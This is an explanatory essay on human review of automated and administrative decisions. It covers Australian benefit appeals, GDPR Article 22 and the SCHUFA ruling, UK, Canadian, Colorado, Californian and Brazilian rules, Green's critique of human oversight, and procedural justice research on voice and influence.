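# Human review of automated and administrative decisions, and the influence it gives the people affected

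## What human review is and what it would mean to have influence

Human review means that a person examines a decision or proposed decision and has the authority to change it. Governments and companies offer it to people facing automated decisions about benefits, loans, jobs or online accounts. Public agencies offered it to people who disagreed with officials long before computers were involved. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. However, a review can take place without giving the affected person any influence over the result.

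### An automated refusal

In an invented but ordinary Australian case, a woman who works irregular shifts claims income support from Centrelink, the benefits service run by the government agency Services Australia. Her employer has reported the same month's wages twice. The reported wages also include a petrol reimbursement, which we will assume should not count as income, but nothing on her file shows that it was a reimbursement. Without either the duplicate wages or the reimbursement, she would be under the income limit. A computer program adds everything up and calculates that she is over it.

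The program's output becomes a decision when someone with the legal power to decide adopts it, or when the law counts the output itself as the decision. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The "Use of computers" section of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. So the woman may be refused before any person has looked at her file.

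A person could have checked the woman's case before the decision took effect. This is built-in review, and it happens whether or not the decision subject (the person the decision is about) asks for it. Counsel, a magazine for British barristers, uses the common phrase "human-in-the-loop" for automated decision-making with human input. A decision is hybrid when a human sees an algorithm's output and keeps final authority. *First contact about a decision and the internal review process*, Services Australia's instructions for staff, requires decision makers to contact claimants before finalising an unfavourable decision, discuss it with them and let them provide new information. An officer who did this would phone the woman, and the petrol money might come up. But an officer can also carry out built-in review by checking a screen and approving the output, without the decision subject ever knowing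 that anyone checked.

Automated systems can also skip a review they are supposed to include. In Australia, legislative changes in 2022 required decision-makers to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support. The employment department later admitted that automatic cancellations had occurred without this step, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

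Review on request happens after a decision, because the person it concerns asked for review. Some writers use "human review" only in this sense. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, which discusses systems that use data about people's mental health, uses the term for a step after the decision, and states that making this step available does not endorse the automation itself, which may need to be prevented instead.

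### What each kind of review may change

If the woman wants a different result, she can go back to the agency, then to an independent tribunal, then to a court. The people who review her case have different powers at each stage.

Internal reconsideration is review by the body that made the decision. She can ask for an explanation, which an experienced staff member gives by phone, or apply for a formal review by an Authorised Review Officer, a senior official who had no part in the original decision. According to Services Australia's *Explanations and formal reviews of a Centrelink decision*, this officer speaks with her where possible, looks at the facts, the law and the policy, and changes the decision if it is wrong. The officer can vary the refusal or replace it with a new decision, as the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* explains. The formal review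 is free, and the agency aims to finish it within 49 days. She should apply within 13 weeks, because if she applies later and wins, she may get the money only from the date of her application.

She may not need a formal review. If she sends in her petrol receipts, a front-line officer can reassess the claim, provided the new outcome is fully favourable to her. The officer notes the reassessment on her record, but under Services Australia's instructions it does not go into the agency's appeals system. Appeal statistics can therefore omit changes that result entirely from what a claimant submitted.

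The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines merits review as a process in which someone other than the first decision-maker reconsiders the facts, law and policy and determines the "correct and preferable" decision. "Preferable" matters where the law allows more than one decision. An agency can conduct the review internally, as the Authorised Review Officer does, but independent review is done by the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in 2024. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure, Chapter 2* (2025), its members remake the decision from the beginning, with only the powers of the original decision-maker. They cannot award a payment that the legislation does not allow. They must give the claimant a reasonable opportunity to present her case, see the documents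 they propose to consider, and make submissions.

The members then affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside. If they set it aside, they either substitute their own decision or send the matter back to the agency with orders or recommendations, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure, Chapter 4* (2025). She will usually get a hearing, but members can decide without one if, for instance, the parties consent or she fails to appear after proper notice, so long as they can adequately determine the issues in her absence. For certain migration cases, a new Act requires them to decide from written material without a hearing, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026). Benefit claimants who are disappointed with the outcome of a first Tribunal review can ask for a second.

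British claimants follow a similar path. The government's guide, *Challenge and appeal a benefit decision*, directs them first to a "mandatory reconsideration" by the department and then to a tribunal. The tribunal can substitute any decision it thinks right, and CPAG, a charity that advises on benefits, warns that the new decision could be less favourable than the old one.

Courts decide a narrower question, whether the decision was lawful. According to the Hobart Community Legal Service, an Australian legal centre, judges in judicial review look at whether the official acted fairly, considered the right factors and stayed within the powers given by the legislation. They do not ask whether they would have granted the claim. A court can order the original decision-maker to decide again but cannot make the new decision itself (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*).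 After the Tribunal, the woman can appeal to the courts only on a question of law. Even if she wins, her case may go back for a new decision, which could be lawful and still go against her.

### What administrative law offers to designers

Lyons and colleagues describe Australian administrative law because they want designers of automated systems to borrow from it. They list the features that help or limit a person who contests a decision, and draw questions for designers from each. A person who has standing to appeal can request a statement of reasons, which gives the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. They ask what such a statement would contain if nobody can follow the program's workings. Internal review usually comes first, and they ask whether an algorithm that carried it out would just return the same result. They also ask what a person may contest: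 the output in their own case, the inputs, the training data, or the rule that turned the inputs into the output.

They use "contestation" for a decision subject's appeal and "contestability" for an expert user's ability to explore a machine learning system and give it feedback. Policy documents mostly don't make this distinction. Australia's AI Ethics Framework, quoted by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) in *Fair and Responsible AI*, uses "contestability" for a timely process through which people can challenge a system's use or output, which is now the usual meaning.

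More importantly, *Designing for Contestation* discusses the limits of individual review. If the program double-counts duplicate wage entries for everybody, the woman's successful challenge corrects her own claim but leaves the fault in place for the next claimant. Lyons and colleagues would leave such recurring errors to an ombudsman or auditor, who can look across many cases.

The framework has a limited basis. The lead author chose the features from her legal training and government experience, and the questions came out of brainstorming. Australian lawmakers also built the system to check human officials, so some of it may not apply to automated decisions. A designer can learn from the list what a person needs to bring a challenge, but not how often a challenge would change anything.

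### Influence, voice and error correction

Outcome influence is the degree to which what a decision subject says or submits changes the result. Measuring it requires comparing the result of a review that includes the person's submission with the result of the same review without it, keeping the reviewer and the rest of the file the same. Suppose D is the original decision, R(s) is the result when the person submits s, and R(0) is the result when they ask for a review but submit nothing. The review changed the decision if R(s) ≠ D, whereas the person influenced the result if R(s) ≠ R(0). A list of overturned decisions contains D and R(s), but not R(0), which nobody observes because that review did not happen.

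Suppose the officer opens a claimant's file, notices that two wage entries cover the same month, and grants the claim before reading her letter. Her arguments played no part in the correction. She caused the change only in the sense that her request started the review, and a blank form would have had the same result.

Or suppose the officer phones her, listens for half an hour to the story of the petrol money, and confirms the refusal. She had voice, which is the chance to state one's case whether or not it changes the result, but she had no influence. She may still feel that the agency treated her fairly. Psychologists make a related distinction between control over the process and control over the decision.

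If the officer instead misses the duplicate entry but reads the petrol receipts, subtracts the amount and grants the claim, the claimant has had influence, and it has corrected an error. Claimants can also have influence without correcting an error. A persuasive claimant might talk a reviewer into a payment that the rules forbid, while a careless one might mention a second job and give the reviewer solid grounds for a refusal that had been doubtful. Where the law leaves the reviewer a real choice, there may be no error to correct, but what the claimant says can still decide the outcome. More influence therefore doesn't always make decisions more accurate or benefit the person who has it.

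Some official records partly distinguish a claimant's influence from a tribunal's different judgment of the same file. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions records why tribunals overturn its decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The categories in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, a copy of material given to Parliament, include new written evidence at the hearing, "cogent oral evidence", and a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. New written evidence and oral evidence suggest influence. A different conclusion on the same facts suggests that the tribunal judged the file differently, although a claimant's argument could have led it to do so. The minister Davies (2024) also acknowledged in *Personal Independence Payment* that the department records only one reason per appeal, so the data may omit others.

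### The steps from a decision to a changed result

The woman's submission can change the result only if she learns of the decision and how to challenge it, asks for a review, and has something relevant to submit. In Britain, a decision letter on universal credit, the main working-age benefit, must state the claimant's right of appeal, her right to ask for written reasons, and the time limits, according to Shelter's *Ways to challenge a universal credit decision*. Whether she asks for a review and what she submits depend a good deal on what the agency told her. Lyons and colleagues observe that a person needs information to understand a decision, decide whether to contest it, and find grounds. If the letter gives "income too high" as its only reason, she may never think to mention the petrol money.

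The rest is out of her hands. The reviewer has to read what she sent, and needs enough time to check it, enough information to test it against (the wage entries themselves, say, and not only their total) and the authority to depart from the first result. Finally, the reviewer has to depart from it because of what she submitted. Different kinds of evidence bear on these steps:

| What must hold | Evidence that bears on it |
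|---|---|
| The person learns of the decision and the route | Legal texts on notice; interviews and surveys of people who received decisions |
| She asks for a review | Appeal rates; interviews with people who did not ask |
| She can submit something relevant | Legal texts on reasons and hearings; interviews and written submissions to inquiries |
| The reviewer reads or hears it | Case reports on how staff worked |
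| The reviewer has the time, information and authority to depart from the first result | Legal texts for authority; case reports for working conditions; experiments that give reviewers wrong outputs |
| The result changes because of what she submitted | Recorded reasons for overturned decisions; experiments that vary the submission and keep the rest of the case fixed |

An experiment that gives reviewers a faulty output, but nothing from the person affected by the decision, measures error correction and cannot show whether anyone could have persuaded the reviewers. In choice experiments and fairness experiments, researchers ask people which process they prefer or how fair a described process seems. The answers can help explain why people want a human reviewer, and perhaps indicate whether they would ask for one, but they cannot show what a reviewer does after receiving the request.

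The losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps in the table holds in 80% of the cases that got past the one before. Only about 26% of people (0.8⁶) would then see their submission change the result. An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change in favour of the person affected, so it leaves out everyone who never heard of the route or never asked for a review. A tribunal could overturn half of the refusals it reviews while most people with a good case never apply. Outsiders can't calculate even this rate for internal reviews at Services Australia. As of 2025, the agency published no data on how many people applied, how long the reviews took or how they ended, according to the Administrative Review Council.

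## The laws and policies that promise a human reviewer

European data protection law gives people a right to human review mainly when no human took a real part in the original decision. Britain has kept that condition, and California has its own version of it. A person's rights can depend on what an employee did before the decision was sent, which the person will rarely know. Legal texts are good evidence of what legislators promised and to whom, but not of whether people get the reviews they were promised.

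### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, such as a bank, an employer or a ministry. Article 22 deals with automated decisions.

A bank might refuse a man a loan because its program has confused his record with that of a namesake who defaulted. Article 22 covers the refusal only if it is a decision about him that is based "solely" on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a loan normally has such an effect, but choosing which advertisement to show someone normally doesn't.

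Most disputes arise over the word "solely". If a bank employee with the power to approve the loan examines the applicant's file properly and then refuses, Article 22 does not apply. But a controller cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a token gesture does not count, according to European regulators' guidelines quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

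By default, the bank may not refuse an applicant through a solely automated decision. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, where EU or national law authorises it, or where he has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Under Article 22(3), a bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention alone might mean that an employee rereads the mixed-up record and confirms the refusal. The right to express his view lets the applicant say that the debts belong to someone else. The right to contest implies that the bank must treat this as a challenge to the result, although the article sets no procedure, deadline or standard for deciding it.

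The article gives him the right to express his view and contest the decision, but it is vague about what the reviewer must do with his objection. The controller provides the reviewer, who may therefore be a colleague of whoever set up the program. The article does not require the reviewer to give reasons, though a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, mentions an explanation of the decision. Article 15 also lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Under the regulators' guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider any additional information the person provides, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

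Benefit claimants may get less protection than loan applicants. A ministry usually automates its decisions under a statute rather than a contract, and the three safeguards do not automatically apply to decisions automated under a statute. The statute must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the legislature chooses those measures.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how Article 22 applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the estimates to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied the score.

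The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper, Eerste Kamer (2025), this means Article 22 applies when the outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated probability, even if a human makes the final decision. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, would have had no duties under the article, and the lender would have been unable to explain a calculation it had never seen.

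Suppose an employee at our applicant's bank signs every refusal and almost never lends to anyone below a certain score. After the SCHUFA ruling, her signature does not keep the case out of Article 22. However, the ruling identifies the agency's score as the decision, so the clearest right to human intervention is against the agency, whose staff can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

The Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. In the case before it, a low score almost always led to refusal. An official who departs from the score in one case out of five is harder to classify. A low override rate can also be misleading, because it might mean either that the official never thinks about the cases or that the scores are usually right.

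### The proposed EU amendment

As of late October 2026, the EU had not amended Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed amending it in the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws. The part on the AI Act had become law, but the part with the GDPR changes had not.

The Commission's draft would have dropped the phrase "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and listed the conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The draft would also have allowed an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would have made the contract exception much easier to use.

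The Council, which represents the member states, restored the "right not to be subject" wording in its May 2026 draft and moved the point about contracts into a recital, according to Barczentewicz (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. Barczentewicz wants looser rules and regrets the change. A lobbying submission in the German Bundestag lobby register (2026) had already complained in April that the Council's wording was practically the same as the current article, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed an earlier draft for the same reason. People with opposite aims read the drafts the same way, which is some reassurance that they have the direction right.

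The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes changes in that position on cookies, research and sensitive data, but none on automated decisions. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the two can negotiate only after that (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

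### The British replacement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means without needing an exception, provided they offer safeguards. Restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

A decision is solely automated under the new articles if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The organisation must then give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

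British law has therefore dropped a ban and widened the safeguards, which now cover solely automated significant decisions made under a statute as well as those based on a contract or consent. A benefit claimant therefore has a clearer right to them than under the European text. But ministers can make regulations declaring that a type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement, so they can change the threshold without a new Act.

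Police and other law enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. These use the same test and the same four safeguards, but only for decisions with adverse effects. A body can withhold the safeguards if, for instance, informing the person would prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision itself, with meaningful human involvement. The law still guarantees a human review in these cases, but the person has no say in it and may not know that a decision was made.

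The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. The draft, issued for consultation, covers how to recognise a solely automated decision, how to judge whether human involvement is meaningful, and what each safeguard requires. The ICO planned to publish a revised impact assessment with the final guidance.

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. Among organisations that have adopted AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are not very informative, because they are self-reported and "checking" could mean fully reconsidering each case or glancing at a list. The ICO also notes that not all of these organisations'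 AI systems make automated decisions.

Only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says the legal category covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead. It infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. That may be right, but an organisation that overestimates how much its staff contribute would use the same labels.

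According to figures cited by the ICO, 55% of financial firms' AI applications involve automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses are fully autonomous. A human is involved somewhere in the other 98%, and whether customers have the new safeguards depends on what that human does.

### What would make the involvement meaningful

The Dutch regulator has gone into more detail. It consulted on guidance in March 2025 and published the result that July, as it announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The consultation draft groups its criteria under four headings:

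| Heading | What an organisation should examine |
|---|---|
| Human | Whether assessors can consider all relevant factors, use their own judgment, and have the competence to do so |
| Technology and design | Automation bias, distrust of algorithms, the interface, the amount and order of the data, and routine |
| Process | When the assessor comes in, the workload, the authority to depart from the output, and support |
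| Governance | How the organisation introduces, trains for, tests and monitors the human's part |

The most demanding of these is about relevant factors. Assessors should be able to decide whether the algorithm used enough data or whether they need more, including information from the person the decision is about. If they aren't free to make that judgment, the regulator says, the decision could still count as solely automated. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and an assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an algorithm flags an unusually large amount as fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma.

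The regulator also recognises that an employer may not want its assessors to judge freely. It imagines a firm that handles insurance claims telling both its assessors and the designers of its algorithm not to favour policyholders too often. Even competent assessors with plenty of time might then be unable to give a claimant a fair review.

But this guidance does not give the warehouse worker a hearing. It is mainly about the human who takes part before a decision is made, and the regulator calls it a tool, not a checklist. The regulator says assessors should be able to contact someone about an odd or missing entry, but adds that a request for more information can itself be unwelcome. It considers the same criteria relevant to a review on request, though it did not write them for that purpose. An organisation could satisfy most of the criteria without speaking to the people it makes decisions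 about.

### How other regimes compare

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it. Departments assign each system one of four levels based on its potential impact. A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while the system can decide alone at the lower two. The directive requires departments to explain decisions and to tell people about existing ways to challenge them, but it does not create a new appeal to a human. Whether an affected person gets a hearing depends on the ordinary law for that type of decision.

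The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Its right to review applies to decisions that an automated system took or supported, not only to "solely automated" ones. A worker can demand an explanation of such a decision, discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority for the role, and then request a review. The platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

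Colorado's legislature passed an AI act in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 2026. The act as passed covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. People would receive the principal reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review of the appeal "if technically feasible". That qualification is odd, since having a person look at a file is seldom technically difficult. It probably gives companies the most room to avoid human review where they make very large numbers of decisions.

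Of these regimes, California's privacy regulations come closest to spelling out the conditions for outcome influence. Businesses must follow the regulations' rules on automated decisions from January 2027. People can opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider relevant information that the person supplies and have the authority to overturn the decision.

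Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. Legislators wanted a human to conduct the review, but the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. A company may therefore automate the review too. People can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision, though companies may withhold trade secrets.

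| Regime | Must the reviewer hear the person? | Be independent? | Give reasons? | Be able to change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Person may express a view | No | Not in the article | Implied by the right to contest; explicit in guidelines |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Person may make representations | No | Information about the decision; no stated duty to explain the review | Implied by the right to contest |
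| Canada's directive | Depends on existing appeal routes | Depends on existing appeal routes | Explanation of the decision | Yes, for the human who decides at the two highest levels |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Worker may discuss the decision with a contact person | No | Yes, in writing | Platform must rectify infringements of rights |
| Colorado's act as passed in 2024 | Person may correct data and appeal | No | Principal reasons for the decision | Implied by the appeal |
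| California's regulations | Must consider what the person supplies | No | Information about the system on request | Yes |
| Brazil, Article 20 | No | No | Criteria and procedures on request | Implied by "review", but the reviewer need not be human |

None of these texts guarantees an independent reviewer. Ordinary administrative law gives Australian benefit claimants more protection on this point. The laws written for automated decisions mostly help people who had no appeal before, such as those dealing with private lenders, employers and platforms.

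### How adding a human can remove the right to challenge

Suppose two banks use the same program and both refuse our loan applicant. The first sends the refusal automatically, so under the GDPR he can ask for a human reviewer, explain that the debts are his namesake's, and contest the decision. At the second bank, an employee with the authority to lend spends ten minutes on his file and refuses without hearing from him, because the debts look real to her. Her involvement means the decision is not solely automated, so he loses all three safeguards unless the SCHUFA ruling covers the case.

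The GDPR still lets him ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, and a complaints scheme might cover the bank. Someone refused by a public agency can usually appeal, whether a human or a program made the decision. But he no longer has the safeguards designed for automated decisions, even though the second bank has done nothing improper.

The law's preference for the second bank is defensible. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them request a review, and the reviewers correct 60% of those cases, 30 people get their loans. A built-in review that catches only 10% of the mistakes would help 100 people, including many who would never have complained. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to worry that few people would request a review. Built-in review can therefore correct more errors, but only those that an employee can find in the file, and the other 900 people have lost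 a right that some would have used.

Organisations also have their own reasons to add a human reviewer, which can spare a government agency from needing a new law. The Dutch regulator advised the government in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) on using algorithms to select people for investigation. According to a parliamentary paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the regulator concluded that agencies need no specific legislation for this if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The same paper raises the question of whether agencies apply the safeguards in practice.

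If the human merely approves what the program produces, the decision still counts as solely automated in law and the safeguards still apply. Our applicant would find this hard to prove, because the bank holds all the information about how long the employee spent on his file, what she could see and how often she disagreed with the program. Drivers for Uber and Ola had to go to court in Amsterdam to argue about what the companies' staff had done.

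California's regulations have a similar gap because they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If an employee understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, neither the opt-out nor the human appeal applies. The Platform Work Directive and Colorado's 2024 text avoid much of the problem because they also cover decisions that an algorithm supported or substantially influenced. A legislature can therefore require both kinds of review, but doing so extends the duty to many more decisions.

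### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that a human in the process offers much protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government, and sorted them by the principle each one emphasises. They include proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about American risk assessment tools.

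Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them proposed or enacted legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion to depart from an algorithm. The most stringent call for "meaningful" human involvement. A Washington State law, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with meaningful human review. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and news reports, so the proportion describes his collection, not all such policies.

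Green mainly objects that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He bases this on research into how people use algorithmic advice, and notes that policymakers who cite such research usually do so to express reservations about human oversight. He therefore also objects that if human reviewers offer little protection, requiring them makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The agency can buy the algorithm without misgivings, and the official at the end of the process takes the blame for its mistakes. Later writers call something similar human-washing.

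He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human in charge. The agency would then publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

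Requiring a written justification and a public review would put the burden of proof on the agency, which should bear it because it has the data and chose the system. It would also deal with errors that affect everyone, which individual appeals handle badly. But agencies could come to treat the justification as paperwork, and the review might attract software vendors and campaigners more readily than claimants. An agency that could not justify its algorithm would fall back on officials working without it, who also make mistakes.

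A more serious reply is that Green's evidence is sound but may not extend to review on request. He defines human oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its output, which is built-in review. His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk assessment's recommendation. A reviewer who acts on request may also have what the person submitted, which the algorithm never had. Even if officials cannot improve on a prediction from the same file, they may well be able to assess new evidence, such as a receipt.

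Green accepts part of this. He doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight, and he agrees that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Institutional oversight and review on request would catch different mistakes. In the Australian example, a public examination might have revealed the double counting of wages before the program refused anyone, but it could not have revealed one claimant's petrol money.

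## Theories of why a human reviewer should matter

Green's objections to human oversight are mostly about accuracy, but people may have other reasons for wanting a human reviewer. Psychologists have two main explanations of why people value being heard, and only one requires that being heard affect the result. Lawyers and philosophers also offer arguments for a human judge that do not depend on how anyone feels about the process.

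### The instrumental and relational accounts

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people want their disputes settled. In *Procedural Justice* (1975) and later work, they separated process control (a party's control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears) from decision control (control over the result). Someone who presents her own case in court has a lot of process control and almost no decision control. Participants in their experiments tended to like this arrangement. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was instrumental, in that they thought people who can't make the decision themselves value process control because it helps them get a good or fair result.

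Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a relational explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. An officer who listens to a benefit claimant shows her that her account is worth hearing, and she may value that even if she gets no money.

Neither pair was writing about automated decisions, but their accounts lead to different expectations about them:

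| What happens to the claimant | Instrumental account | Relational account |
|---|---|---|
| An officer hears her before deciding | Fairer than no hearing | Fairer than no hearing |
| An officer hears her after the decision is final | No fairer | Fairer, if the officer seems to listen |
| A program reads her receipts and reliably corrects the refusal | Fairer than no hearing | Little fairer, because nobody has listened |

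People who want a human reviewer for purely instrumental reasons should accept a program instead once it corrects mistakes more reliably. If claimants' reasons are purely relational, however, an agency could satisfy them with polite officers who never change a decision. Conjoint experiments, which randomly vary the features of a process, have since tested the two accounts against each other.

People may also care about fairness for reasons unrelated to their own case. In a review of research on fairness at work, Cropanzano et al. (2001) list a "moral virtues" model alongside the instrumental and relational ones. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to judge people could object when an automated system refuses a stranger, even if the stranger does not mind.

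### Whether voice needs to have an effect

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the two accounts in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set a work goal for 179 undergraduates. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others gave it only after hearing that the goal was fixed, and the rest had no say.

The students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to influence the goal, and then those who had no say. A purely instrumental account has trouble explaining why speaking too late still made the procedure seem fairer than not speaking at all. The students' sense of control explained part of the benefit of voice but not all of it.

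The gap between speaking early and speaking late fits the instrumental account but doesn't prove it. Asking for someone's opinion after making up your mind is a bit rude, so the relational account could also explain some of the gap. A student with a slightly unwelcome goal also has much less at stake than a claimant with no income.

Robert Folger had earlier found that giving people a voice can backfire. In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), he reported an experiment in which another person divided up the participants' pay. Some participants could tell this person what they thought was fair, and the pay either improved over time or stayed unfair. People who speak up and see nothing change may resent the result more than if nobody had asked them, which psychologists call the frustration effect.

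The two findings may differ because people had been led to expect different things. The late speakers in the 1990 experiment knew that the goal would not change, whereas Folger's participants complained about unfair pay while the payments were still coming, so they had reason to hope for an answer. A claimant who asks for a review is closer to Folger's participants, since the agency has told her that the decision might change. If reviewers almost never change decisions, the offer of review could leave her angrier than a plain refusal would.

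Later experiments varied the expectation directly. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants assessed their own written work after researchers promised them one of three levels of influence over its evaluation. Those who valued the chance to speak more highly also tended to see the process and result as fairer. However, the same participants reported both their appreciation and their sense of fairness, so a good mood might have raised both scores. Two laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice* (2000) found that people's motivation to speak up depended on the characteristics of the authority that would hear their grievance. A promise of human review may therefore mean little to a claimant until she knows who the reviewer will be.

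People might also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to voice. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) collects explanations of why people favour human decision-makers even when algorithms perform better. These include a desire for agency, moral discomfort, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, and a tendency to forgive human mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. The paper's examples of agency include navigating without an app and planning one's own holiday. People make these choices for themselves, but a claimant does not decide her own case, whether an officer or a program handles it. The belief in unique knowledge seems more relevant to review, and it could be correct if the reviewer learns something from the claimant that the program never had.

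### Discretion and the cases a rule did not foresee

Suppose a rule stops the payments of anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses both because her father is dying. A program can apply the rule perfectly and still produce a result that nobody who wrote the rule would have wanted. A human reviewer with discretion could make an exception.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right based on this idea. Under it, anyone judging a rule derived from data should consider individualization, uncertainty and harm. In the claimant's case, that would mean asking how closely the rule fits her circumstances, how uncertain its result is for someone like her, and how badly a mistake would hurt her. Not everyone is an exception, but the more a wrong decision would harm someone, the harder the decision-maker should look for signs that they might be one. This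 doesn't necessarily require a human in every case. A program could refer uncertain cases to staff, although it can't be expected to take a dying father into account if it has no data about him.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation changes the nature of a decision because it favours what can be counted. A file might record two missed appointments but not the reason for them. They add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. But they also say that humans often review algorithms' output badly. Their argument therefore supports human judgment more strongly than it supports human review of automated decisions.

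Discretion also gives power to the reviewer, who might not use it to help the claimant. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, model an employment service in which a "strategic" decision-maker chooses an algorithm to serve public goals and a "practical" one, the caseworker, makes the final decision about each job seeker. The algorithm might recommend a training course based on someone's chances of finding work. The caseworker sees information that the algorithm doesn't have. This could include a good reason for a career gap, but also the person's race, which might bias the caseworker.

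If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the strategic decision-maker no longer controls which goals the system serves. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that even if caseworkers may alter only a small share of recommendations, ignoring their behaviour can lead the strategic decision-maker to choose the wrong algorithm. One cautious response is to work out the worst result that caseworkers could produce with each algorithm and choose the algorithm whose worst result is best. In their experiment on a standard machine learning dataset, a limited number of changes could have a large effect.

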